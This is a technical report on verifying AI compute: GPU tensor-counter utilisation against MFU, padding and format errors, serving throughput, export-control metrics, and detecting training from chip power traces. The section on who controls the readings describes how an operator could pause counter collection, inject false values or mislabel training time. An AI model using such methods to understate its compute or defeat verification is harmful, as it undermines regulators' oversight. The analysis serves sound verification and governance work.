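Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on matrix multiplications. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes 2MNK operations, so timing the multiplication gives its true utilisation. They ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, each for five minutes. The chips were the H100 and the GPU in the GB200, a Blackwell product. The table gives the average difference between OFU and true utilisation, in percentage points. TF32 is a reduced-precision format for work that would otherwise use 32-bit numbers.

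| Chip and format | OFU as measured | After correcting for padding |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, FP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

The paper's headline accuracy, within two percentage points, is for the corrected figures. The correction requires profiling each multiplication to see how many operations the chip executed. A monitor covering thousands of unknown jobs can't do this, so the uncorrected figures in the middle column are the relevant ones for it. They are still good, although in TF32 on the H100 one multiplication in seven was off by more than five points. On the GB200, the correction halved the error in TF32 but hardly changed it in the other formats, and an underestimate of about one point remained. Pedersen and colleagues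 suspect that reading the counters 10,000 times a second caused this underestimate.

Padding causes most of the error on the H100. The software divides a matrix into tiles, often 128 or 256 numbers on a side, and rounds the matrix's dimensions up to fill whole tiles. With tiles 256 wide, a dimension of 1,000 becomes 1,024, which adds 2.4% to the work, while a dimension of 300 becomes 512, which adds 71%. Some kernels also group tiles into clusters and round up again to a whole number of clusters. For square matrices at least 4,096 on a side, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 2 to 3% extra operations when the sides were multiples of 128, and about 5% when they were not. The worst cases were about 9% and 12%, respectively. For matrices smaller than 512 on a side, the extra work could exceed 50%.

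Clock speed introduces a different error because each reading captures a single instant, whereas tensor activity is averaged over the whole interval. These errors mostly cancel over a long job. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, with OFU at about 55%, reading the clock every 30 seconds instead of every second changed the average OFU by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

That test kept the chip busy throughout, but real jobs have pauses. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) examined H100s at RWTH Aachen University and noticed that the share of active cycles could exceed the share of active time. A chip slows its clock when idle, so an idle second contains fewer cycles than a busy one. They compared two cycle-based readings with Nvidia's profiler on scientific programs and found average differences of 28 and 9 points. When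 they adjusted for clock speed and idle time, the differences fell to 2.3 and 1.0. Some of the original gap arose because the profiler covered only the time when kernels ran, so OFU's error would not necessarily be that large.

Pauses in a job can make OFU inaccurate when it is calculated from a single clock reading. Suppose an H100 works for 10 seconds at 1,800 million cycles per second, with its tensor cores active half the time, and then idles for 20 seconds at 345 million. Over the 30 seconds, its tensor cores are active for 36% of cycles, and its true OFU is 16%. The calculated OFU is 36% if the clock is read during the working period and 7% if it is read during the idle period. The average of many randomly timed readings is still correct, but a single reading of a job that stops and starts is nearly useless. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of DCGM readings, now lists running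 totals of tensor-active cycles. Multiplying such a total by the operations per cycle should avoid the problem, because it requires no clock reading.

Dividing by the wrong maximum clock speed also makes OFU inaccurate. Most of an H100 can run at 1,980 million cycles per second, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 million in the formats that AI work uses. Dividing by the higher figure makes OFU about 8% too low. Nvidia has not published a separate tensor-core clock for the GB200, so Pedersen and colleagues used the general maximum of 2,062 million, which reproduces the advertised peak rate.

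OFU leaves out arithmetic on the chip's general-purpose cores, such as the steps that normalise results between matrix multiplications. This matters little for language models, because matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations in a transformer layer in an earlier study cited by Pedersen and colleagues, and MFU formulas usually omit the rest too. Someone could hide matrix arithmetic from the tensor counter by moving it to the general-purpose cores, but the work would take roughly 16 times as long on an H100, where those cores perform 256 operations per cycle in each block, against 4,096 for the tensor cores.

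### Testing it on 608 training jobs

Real training involves pauses, data exchanges between chips and a mix of matrix sizes. To test OFU under these conditions, Pedersen and colleagues compared it with MFU on 608 training jobs that a research group inside Nvidia ran on H100s over two weeks in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. All of them ran on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, which calculates MFU from a formula for the model's operations. The researchers calculated OFU from readings taken every 30 seconds.

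The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% for MFU and 25.0% for OFU, but the two figures often differed for individual jobs. The mean absolute error was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average utilisation, and the gap exceeded 10 points in about one job in five. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the two figures rise exactly in line with each other. It rose to 0.78 after the researchers removed 82 jobs for which the software had used a faulty formula.

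Removing those jobs was reasonable, because the faults were in the software and a corrected formula brought the figures closer. But the researchers looked for faults where the two measures differed most. A faulty formula that happened to agree with the counter would have stayed in the sample, so 0.78 may be somewhat too high. Correlation also can't reveal a consistent error, since a counter that always showed twice the true value would still have a correlation of 1.

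Even after the removal, 16.7% of the remaining jobs differed by more than 10 points. The paper states that significant differences consistently came from incorrect formulas, but the two faults it describes don't seem to explain all of these cases. For instance, the 48 jobs on 16 GPUs had an average error of 12.2 points on an average MFU of 23.8%, and the paper doesn't explain why. Recomputation could account for some of the error, and so could number formats, because the researchers calculated every job's MFU from the BF16 peak, which would make it up to twice the correct value for a job in FP8.

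Large jobs, which matter most for legal thresholds, matched much better. At 40% utilisation, even 768 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations. Among the 158 jobs on 768 or more GPUs, the average error for each size of job was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points, or 2 to 12% of the reported MFU. That would be well within the European Commission's 30% margin. However, these jobs may have involved only a few different models. The nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs all had an MFU of about 13.6%, which suggests that they were restarts of a single run.

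### When the software has the wrong formula

Reported MFU and the counters' figure differed most for a group of jobs on 288 GPUs. One of them was training a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. Its reported MFU of 54.27% made it look like one of the most efficient jobs in Nvidia's clusters, but the counters gave 25.58%.

The model compressed its intermediate results from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before sending them to the experts (the parts of the model that each process only some of the tokens). Megatron-LM's formula counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, which inflated the count about threefold, although nothing was wrong with the training itself. With the correct formula, MFU was 18.45%.

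The counters correctly showed that the reported figure was far too high, but their own figure was still 39% above the corrected MFU. The paper doesn't explain the remaining gap. Padding is a plausible cause, because dividing tokens among many experts produces small matrices. Recomputation may also have contributed. If the whole gap consisted of operations that don't count towards the developer's EU total, a total calculated from the counters would have been 28% off by the Commission's definition, barely inside the margin. With the original MFU, the developer would have reported nearly three times the true total.

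A second fault affected a model with 8 billion parameters that mixed several kinds of layer, including Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. The formula treated every layer as ordinary attention followed by a dense block, and so gave an MFU of 24.51% against an OFU of 15.56%. Once the formula counted each kind of layer separately, the MFU for later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs was about 18%, within one percentage point of the OFU.

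Such errors are likely to recur, because developers often change their models' designs and a wrong formula doesn't make the model worse. In both cases the error overstated the number of operations, so a developer near a threshold would have reason to correct it. A formula that left out a new kind of layer would understate the number, and the developer would have less reason to look for the mistake. Counters help because they don't depend on anyone's description of the model.

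### The same reading in different number formats

The tensor counter counts active cycles whatever the number format, so one formula measures efficiency for every job. This is a serious limitation for counting operations, because a chip performs more of them per cycle in formats with fewer bits. An OFU of 40% for an hour on one GB200 GPU corresponds to 3.6 × 10^18 operations in FP16 and four times as many in FP4. The table below extends the calculation to 10,000 of these GPUs running for 30 days.

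| Format | Peak rate, trillion per second | One GPU, one hour at 40% | 10,000 GPUs, 30 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 1,250 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 2,500 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 7.2 × 10^18 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| FP4 | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

If all these operations count, the run is above the EU's threshold in every format but above the American threshold of 10^26 only in FP4, even though the OFU reading would be the same in each format.

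Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect in a long training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that combined BF16, FP8 and FP4. While debugging, the team sometimes switched to BF16 alone. The number of operations per second stayed about the same, but OFU went up because the same arithmetic took more cycles. OFU correctly showed that the tensor cores were busier, but anyone using it to track the amount of computation would have wrongly concluded that the GPUs were doing more.

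When a model uses a mixture of formats, the correct peak rate is the total number of operations divided by the time they would take at each format's peak. If half the operations are in FP4 and half in BF16, the peak on a GB200 is 4,000 trillion operations per second, not the simple average of 6,250 trillion, because the BF16 half takes four times as long. With this method, OFU and MFU agreed to within one point on average over 711 hours, with a correlation of 0.977 across the run's 174 jobs. But the method requires knowing how many operations the model performed in each format, which tensor activity doesn't measure.

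The more detailed counters do not fill the gap either. Nvidia's catalogue has separate readings for integer, half-precision and double-precision tensor work, but none specifically for FP8 or FP4. The categories also may not match the format the programmer chose, since Pedersen and colleagues found that Nvidia's library could send TF32 multiplications to the FP16 units. Knowing the format solves most of the problem, but less of it for formats with fewer bits. When the researchers used OFU to predict the speedup of large multiplications over TF32, the prediction was 4% too high for BF16, 7% for FP8 and 11% for FP4.

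### What the memory and link counters add

A low OFU has several possible explanations. According to NVIDIA, a tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the processor blocks were fully active the whole time, that all of them were for a fifth of the time, or some combination. The chip may have been short of work, or waiting for memory or other chips. Ding and colleagues criticise single-score benchmarks for a similar reason, so they record the timing of every kernel and exchange.

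DCGM's memory counter gives the share of cycles in which data moved to or from main memory, and in practice it reaches at most about 80%. Together with OFU, it allows a rough estimate of operations per byte. Suppose an H200 working in BF16 has an OFU of 40% and a memory reading of 30%, and each active memory cycle carries a full load. It then performs 396 trillion operations and moves 1.4 trillion bytes per second, or about 275 operations per byte. That is above the chip's ridge point of 206, so the work is probably compute-bound. An OFU of 1% with a memory reading of 75% gives fewer than 3 operations per byte, which indicates memory-bound work. Because these readings are averages, a chip that alternated between two kinds of work could produce a ratio that fits neither.

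The link counters record bytes sent and received over NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring chips, and PCIe, the connection to the rest of the machine. A byte is the same size whatever the number format, so these totals avoid the tensor counter's ambiguity. They can show that chips are working together, since chips training one model have to exchange gradients. But they do not identify the data, and averaging hides its timing. One gigabyte within a second produces the same reading whether it arrives steadily or in a burst, and DCGM can take readings at most ten times a second.

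### Serving remains untested

Pedersen and colleagues intended OFU to cover both training and serving, but every production job they report was a training job. Their controlled tests don't cover serving either, because they used random matrix sizes rather than the very unequal dimensions that occur when a model generates text for a few users.

In principle, the error could be much larger for such work. With 8 tokens at a time and tiles 128 high, padding would multiply the operations by 16. The software might avoid this by choosing smaller tiles or by using the general-purpose cores, but the tensor counter would not count operations on those cores. OFU would be low either way, so the error in percentage points would be small, but a total operation count calculated from OFU could be wrong by a large factor. This also affects measurements of training compute, because reinforcement learning and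 synthetic data both involve generating text.

### Who controls the readings

All of these tests depend on nobody altering the readings. That is a reasonable assumption within one company, since the people who run the clusters and the people who train models on them both benefit from finding faults. An outside verifier can't assume it, because NVIDIA requires administrator rights on the machine to collect these counters, and the administrator is normally the operator.

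The operator can also use a DCGM command to pause collection for a whole machine, which leaves blank values in the record. A gap isn't proof of cheating, because Nvidia's developer tools need the same counters and operators may pause collection to use them. Chips from the H100's generation onwards have a newer interface for similar readings, and Wassermann and colleagues saw no conflict between it and the developer tools, so a verifier could insist on continuous readings from recent chips. That would deal with gaps but not with false values. Nvidia's catalogue mentions a test command that accepts "injectable fields", which are readings a tester can insert artificial values into.

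Genuine readings also have to be matched to the right job. In its own clusters, NVIDIA combines the counters with records from Slurm, the software that assigns jobs to machines. An operator could understate a training run without altering the counters by labelling some of its chip time as evaluation or failed experiments, which the EU total excludes.

If a verifier could trust the readings, they would give a considerably tighter upper limit on computation than chip-hours do. Padding, recomputation and pointless multiplications only raise OFU. With a small allowance for sampling error and general-purpose arithmetic, chips that averaged 40% OFU over a month could not have performed much more than 40% of the operations possible in their fastest format. But the verifier could trust the readings only if the hardware protected them from the operator.

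## Serving a model: when memory sets the pace

Chip time is a worse guide to the number of operations performed in decode, where memory bandwidth usually limits speed, than in almost any other AI work. The amount of arithmetic the chip does each time it reads the parameters depends on how many users share that read and how long their conversations are, which outsiders normally don't know.

### One user on one H200

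Suppose an operator runs a dense model with 70 billion parameters on a single H200 and stores the parameters in FP8. At one byte each, they fill 70 of the chip's 141 gigabytes of memory. At peak, the chip can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory and perform about 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second.

With one user and a short conversation, reading the parameters takes 14.6 milliseconds per token. Each token requires 140 billion operations, 2 per parameter, which would take 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Reading therefore limits the chip to about 69 tokens a second, or 9.6 trillion operations per second, which is 0.5% of its peak. With more users, the chip can generate one token for each of them every time it reads the parameters. If stored conversations were small enough to ignore, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading at 206 users.

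A real chip may not reach 0.5% of its peak computing speed, because the calculation assumes that the chip reads memory at full bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports timings of single-user decoding on four Nvidia chips, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The L4, a small chip with slow memory, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. Fixed delays between the many small tasks in each step probably explain much of the H100's shortfall, and they should matter less for a model ten times larger. If the H200 in the example also reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, it would run at 0.13% of its peak computing speed.

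### Room for 13 users, not 206

Real conversations are too large to ignore, because each needs its own KV cache, which holds two sets of numbers per token, called keys and values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

where the key-value heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so it stores 163,840 numbers per token. In FP8, a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes up 5.2 gigabytes. The H200 has 71 gigabytes left after loading the parameters, which is enough for 13 such conversations. Storing 206 of them would take about 1,080 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory of eight H200s.

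Reading the caches also takes time. With 13 users, each step requires reading 70 gigabytes of parameters and 68 gigabytes of cache, which takes 28.8 milliseconds. By Singh's formula, attention also adds 4 operations per cached token for each element of a head. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads (eight share each set of keys and values), so with 32,000 cached tokens attention adds 84 billion operations to the 140 billion given by the rule of 2 operations per parameter. At this length, the rule therefore leaves out more than a third of the arithmetic.

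In total, the chip performs 13 × 224 billion operations in 28.8 milliseconds, or 101 trillion per second. That is 5.1% of its peak (3.2% without the attention arithmetic). The table compares this with results for other numbers of users and conversation lengths.

| Users and length of conversation | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens written per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
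| 1 user, very short | 70 GB | 14.6 ms | 69 | 0.5% |
| 1 user, 32,000 tokens | 75 GB | 15.7 ms | 64 | 0.7% |
| 13 users, 32,000 tokens | 138 GB | 28.8 ms | 452 | 5.1% |
| 86 users, 5,000 tokens | 140 GB | 29.3 ms | 2,940 | 23% |
| 206 users, ignoring the cache | 70 GB | 14.6 ms | 14,100 | 100% |

An operator would often spread such a model over several chips, which leaves more room for conversations. Eight H200s could hold 201 users with 32,000 tokens each, almost the 206 needed in the first calculation. They would still run at only about 10% of their peak, even if the links between them caused no delay. Each extra user adds 5.2 gigabytes to read per token but only 224 billion operations, or 43 operations per byte. The H200 needs about 412 operations per byte to reach its FP8 peak, so with conversations this long, adding users could not raise utilisation much above 10%.

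These figures assume that every conversation is at its full length, that attention can run at the FP8 rate and that the software wastes no memory. The last assumption is realistic only for newer software, which allocates memory in small pages and loses less than 4% of the cache space. Singh reports that older systems, which reserved a block of memory for each conversation in advance, lost 60 to 80%. At that rate, the H200 would hold between two and five users.

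The number format of the cache matters as much. With the same model and conversation length, the chip would hold 6 users and run at 2.5% of its peak with a 16-bit cache, or hold 27 users and run at 10% with a 4-bit cache. The model's design matters even more. In Singh's comparison of six models, all with 16-bit caches, the cache takes from 0.07 to 0.82 megabytes per token.

### How far apart the two measures are

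With 13 users and long conversations, the H200 performs 3.6 × 10^17 operations in an hour. At its FP8 peak it would perform 7.1 × 10^18, so multiplying chip-hours by the peak rate overstates the operations by a factor of 20. The factor is 206 with one user and a short conversation, and about 4 with 86 users and medium-length conversations. Assuming 50% utilisation, as the European Commission does in its examples, would only halve these factors.

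A count of operations understates how much service a group of chips provides. The H200 with 13 users appears to be 95% idle, but its memory is full and it can't generate tokens any faster. Training a model in FP8 at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s would reach 10^25 operations in 15 days. If each chip instead served 13 users with long conversations, the fleet would take 114 days to reach the same total and would generate about 45 trillion tokens. Measured in operations per day, the serving fleet would look about an eighth as large as the training fleet, though both run 10,000 H200s around the clock.

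### What serving techniques do to the count

Batching users together greatly reduces the chip time per token without changing the number of model operations per token. In the example, a token takes 14.6 milliseconds of chip time with one user, 2.2 with 13 and 0.34 with 86. Serving software rebuilds the batch at every step as requests arrive and finish, so chip time per token changes from moment to moment. It also depends on how the operator has configured the software. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) compares two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and traces most of the performance gap between them to the setting for chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces so that the chip can process them alongside other users' decoding.

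Prompt caching reduces the number of operations needed to serve a request. If several requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the earlier part of a conversation, the operator can keep the keys and values from the first request and reuse them. For the 70-billion-parameter model, processing a prompt of 32,000 tokens takes about 5.8 × 10^15 operations, and writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 2.2 × 10^14. If the whole prompt is already in the cache, the operations for the request fall by a factor of about 27, and the user gets the same answer. The chip still reads the cached data for every token it writes, so decoding is no faster.

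In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the large model processes five positions per pass and the user receives three tokens on average, the large model executes 233 billion operations per token delivered instead of 140 billion. This is an increase of two-thirds, because some guesses are wrong and their arithmetic is discarded. But the large model reads its parameters only once for every three tokens, so a single user gets about 200 tokens a second (slightly fewer after allowing for the small model's work) instead of 69, and chip time per token falls by almost two-thirds.

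Mixture-of-experts models need fewer operations per token but not less memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which takes 74 billion operations, not counting attention, but all the parameters have to be stored. *BOOST* (2026) gives the size of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, as 670 gigabytes, so holding it in memory takes at least five H200s. With a single user, the chips read only the experts that each token passes through. With many users, the tokens together pass through nearly every expert, so the chips read almost the whole model at each step. The calculation that gave 206 users for the dense model shows that DeepSeek-V3 would need about 3,700 users per copy to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. The cache is less of an obstacle here, because DeepSeek's models compress it to about 1 gigabyte per user for 32,000 tokens.

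Large operators often run prefill and decode on separate machines so that long prompts don't delay other users' answers. This doesn't change the operations per token in either stage, but it means no single utilisation figure describes the service. An observer would overestimate the fleet's operations by sampling only prefill machines and underestimate them by sampling only decode machines.

### What real services achieve

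Published throughput figures offer a check on the example, though they mostly come from DeepSeek's models, which differ in design from the 70-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek released figures for 24 hours of its own service in February 2025, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. Each machine, with eight H800 chips, handled about 73,700 input tokens a second or wrote about 14,800 output tokens a second. The average cache length was 4,989 tokens. However, 56.3% of the input tokens came from a stored cache, so a prefill machine processed only about 32,000 tokens a second.

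LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, published two benchmarks. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) used 96 H100s and prompts of 2,000 tokens. *Together with SGLang* (2025) used prompts of 4,096 tokens on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sells in China. The developers of vLLM report 2,200 tokens a second per H200, presumably output tokens. The table converts each throughput into operations per second, at 74 billion operations per token, and compares the result with the chip's FP8 peak. The H20 figure is based on eight chips per machine, and the operation counts exclude attention.

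| Service | Chip | Input tokens per second per chip | Share of peak | Output tokens per second per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | H800 | 4,000 | 15% | 1,850 | 7% |
| SGLang benchmark | H100 | 6,500 | 24% | 2,800 | 10% |
| vLLM benchmark | H200 | – | – | 2,200 | 8% |
| SGLang benchmark | H20 | 2,100 | 52% | 710 | 18% |

Some of these shares are too low because they leave out attention. DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, has the same kind of compressed cache. Singh's dimensions for it imply that attention adds about 80 billion operations per output token at a cache length of 5,000, if the software works directly on the compressed data. In that case, DeepSeek's own decode machines ran at closer to 15% of their peak than 7%. Even so, the three full-power chips ran at far below the utilisation that developers expect in training.

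For the service as a whole, the gap is smaller than the one-chip example suggests. Dividing DeepSeek's daily token totals (608 billion in, 168 billion out) by the throughput per machine implies that about 227 machines were running on average. Counting only the tokens they actually processed, these machines performed about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a day, or 10% of their FP8 peak. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training averaged 17% on the same scale. At that rate, the service would match pre-training's chip-hours in 61 days and its operations in about 103 days. Chip-hours therefore overstated serving relative to training by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 8 in the one-chip example. DeepSeek had many short conversations and enough traffic to fill large batches, so a smaller operator with the same chips would probably reach a lower share of their peak.

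Ignoring the stored cache would have produced a larger error, because multiplying all 608 billion input tokens by 74 billion operations per token overstates the prefill work by a factor of 2.3. The error is larger still for AI agents, which resend a growing conversation at every step. vLLM (2026) reports up to 130,000 total tokens per second per GPU for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a SemiAnalysis benchmark of agent work. Even the smaller DeepSeek-V3 would need 9,600 trillion operations per second to process that many tokens from scratch, about 96% of the FP4 peak of a GB200's GPU, so most of the tokens almost certainly came from a cache.

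### Which unit to report

A regulator or cloud provider could ask for serving to be reported in operations, tokens, bytes moved or chip-hours. The table gives all four measures for one hour on one H200 running the 70-billion-parameter model. The last row is for an H200 in a cluster training the same model in FP8 at 40% utilisation.

| Work | Chip-hours | Operations | Bytes read from memory | Tokens written or trained on |
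|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, very short conversation | 1 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 17 × 10^15 | 0.25 million |
| 13 users, 32,000 tokens each | 1 | 3.6 × 10^17 | 17 × 10^15 | 1.6 million |
| 86 users, 5,000 tokens each | 1 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 17 × 10^15 | 10.6 million |
| Training | 1 | 2.8 × 10^18 | Varies | 6.8 million |

As long as memory is the limit, an efficient chip reads at close to full speed whether it has one user or 86, so total bytes moved adds little information beyond chip-hours. Nvidia's memory counter already gives a rough measure of bytes moved, which may still help predict power draw. Enskat and Wiesner conclude that predicting the power draw of strongly memory-bound work requires a memory-bandwidth reading alongside MFU.

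Memory traffic also grows for reasons that have little to do with the value of the service. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) reports that the total cache reading for an answer grows with the answer length times the prompt length, plus the square of the answer length. A model that reasons at length before replying can therefore move far more bytes per token than one that answers briefly.

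Tokens are closest to what the customer receives, and operators already count them for billing, but the computation per token varies widely. An output token from the 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 to 224 billion operations, depending on the length of the conversation. An output token from DeepSeek-V3 takes 74 billion, excluding attention, and an input token read from the cache takes almost none. Total tokens, the figure in vLLM's headline, is the worst token count to use because it adds all of these together.

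Operations remain the right unit for judging whether a model has crossed a training threshold, for instance because the developer used it to generate synthetic data. But operation counts are close to useless for judging how many people a fleet can serve, or how many AI agents it can run at once, without the length of the conversations.

The most informative report would probably combine several of these. For each model, the operator would state the number of active parameters, the average conversation length, separate totals for output tokens, newly processed input tokens and cached input tokens, and the chip-hours used on each type of chip. Anyone could then calculate the operations and use the chip-hours to identify impossible claims. DeepSeek already prices cached input separately from other input, so at least one company has the records.

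There are two serious objections. First, companies that keep their models secret would reveal the models' size, and the traffic figures would interest competitors. Second, a verifier who doesn't trust the operator can't check the token totals from outside, because the chips don't count tokens. Chip-hours and memory readings are easier to check against hardware, but they are the least informative about the service.

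The compressed caches in the newest models make independent estimates even harder. LMSYS (2026) explains that DeepSeek V4 mixes several kinds of attention, so for a request of 10,000 tokens it stores only the last 128 in full and compresses the rest. Someone who knew only the number of layers and heads could no longer use Singh's formula to work out how many users fit on a chip.

### Memory in the export rules

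US export controls on AI chips involve the same choice of units, but they measure a chip's capability rather than its past use. Their main unit, total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800 in either BF16 (989 × 16) or FP8 (1,979 × 8). TPP therefore avoids one weakness of the European threshold, which counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 one.

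The first version of the controls, in October 2022, also used the speed of a chip's links to other chips as a criterion. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, replaced this criterion with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so both new criteria measured arithmetic, not memory.

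The H20 shows that a limit on arithmetic makes a chip slow at training and at reading prompts but barely affects how fast it writes answers to a few users. LMSYS lists its peak as 148 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 296 trillion in FP8, 15% of the H800's, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370. But it has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. With the 70-billion-parameter model and one user, an H20 would write a token every 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 every 20.9. Processing a 32,000-token prompt would take the H20 at least 20 seconds, compared with 3 for the H100. LMSYS describes H20s as widely available, and the Chinese company Ant Group runs very large clusters of them.

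Memory bandwidth alone would also be a misleading measure, because serving many users at once takes both bandwidth and arithmetic speed. In the two LMSYS benchmarks, a machine with H20s wrote 26% as many output tokens as one with H100s and processed 32% as many input tokens. The comparison is rough because the tests used different prompt lengths and probably different response-time targets. Still, the H20's output was well above the 15% expected from its arithmetic speed and much further below the 119% expected from its bandwidth.

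According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, BIS first moved towards controlling memory in December 2024, when it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor in an AI accelerator. In January 2026 it added memory bandwidth to its criteria for complete accelerators. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports from the United States to China and Macau. BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets other conditions. DRAM is the ordinary type of main memory and includes high-bandwidth memory. An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications before each shipment.

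The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, passes both tests, and BIS names it as an example alongside AMD's MI325X. A Blackwell chip with a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second fails both. A tariff that President Trump imposed the same week sets ranges for the two measures instead. According to Mondaq (2026), the 25% rate applies to chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, or to chips within a second, even narrower pair of ranges. Ranges this narrow identify particular products, and the first pair clearly describes the H200.

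The new memory limit closes only part of the gap. It affects how BIS reviews applications for chips that already need a licence, but adds no chips to the control list. A successor to the H20 with low arithmetic throughput and very fast memory could escape the limit if its TPP and performance density kept it off that list.

The definition of bandwidth also covers only DRAM. Some companies build chips for serving around SRAM, a faster kind of memory inside the processor itself. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* names Groq and d-Matrix as examples. The bandwidth of that memory appears not to count towards the 6,500, although it serves the same purpose in decode. (D-Matrix's latest chip stacks DRAM under the processor instead, which should count.)

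A later rule again limited only arithmetic performance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule treats the two chips as equal, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth and would serve the 70-billion-parameter model proportionally faster. If the rule counts H20s at all, about 5,000 of them would reach the same total, with more than five times the memory bandwidth of 750 H200s.

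## Telling training from inference at a single chip

Some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs but allow inference (running a finished model), so a verifier would need to know which of the two a chip is doing. Telling them apart may be easier than counting operations, because training and inference load a chip's arithmetic units and memory in different patterns over time. Three experiments in 2026 tested whether a sensor on a single chip can detect the difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind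 of probe, but its detector learned only from work the operator had declared.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June | September | November |
| Sensor | Nine built-in readings | Probe on the power cable | Probe on the power cable |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips | Nine Nvidia GPU models, at most eight GPUs together | One H200 | One H200 |
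| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work | 23.4 hours of current |
| Question asked | Is this training? | Is this training, inference or neither? | Is this the declared work? |
| Main result | 98.2% of 30-second windows correct | 97% of recordings correct, on models not seen in fitting | All 188 scored training episodes found, with a median delay of 3 seconds |

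### How training shows up in the power draw

Inference runs only forward passes, while each training step also includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass, and an optimizer update. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) timed the training of six language models on A100 chips. The forward pass took 29 to 34% of the time, the backward pass 58 to 65%, and the update and synchronisation between chips together took 3 to 11%.

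*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power draw of individual GPUs ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. It found a short interval of high power during the forward pass and a longer, more variable one during the backward pass. The backward pass therefore seems to use more energy mainly because it lasts longer, not because it draws more power.

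Total energy use can't show whether a chip is training a model or running one, because a power sensor doesn't count tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, which Rahman and Tajdari regard as a constraint that no operator can escape. But a chip that processes three times as many tokens in inference uses about as much energy as one that trains, so a detector has to use the pattern of power use over time.

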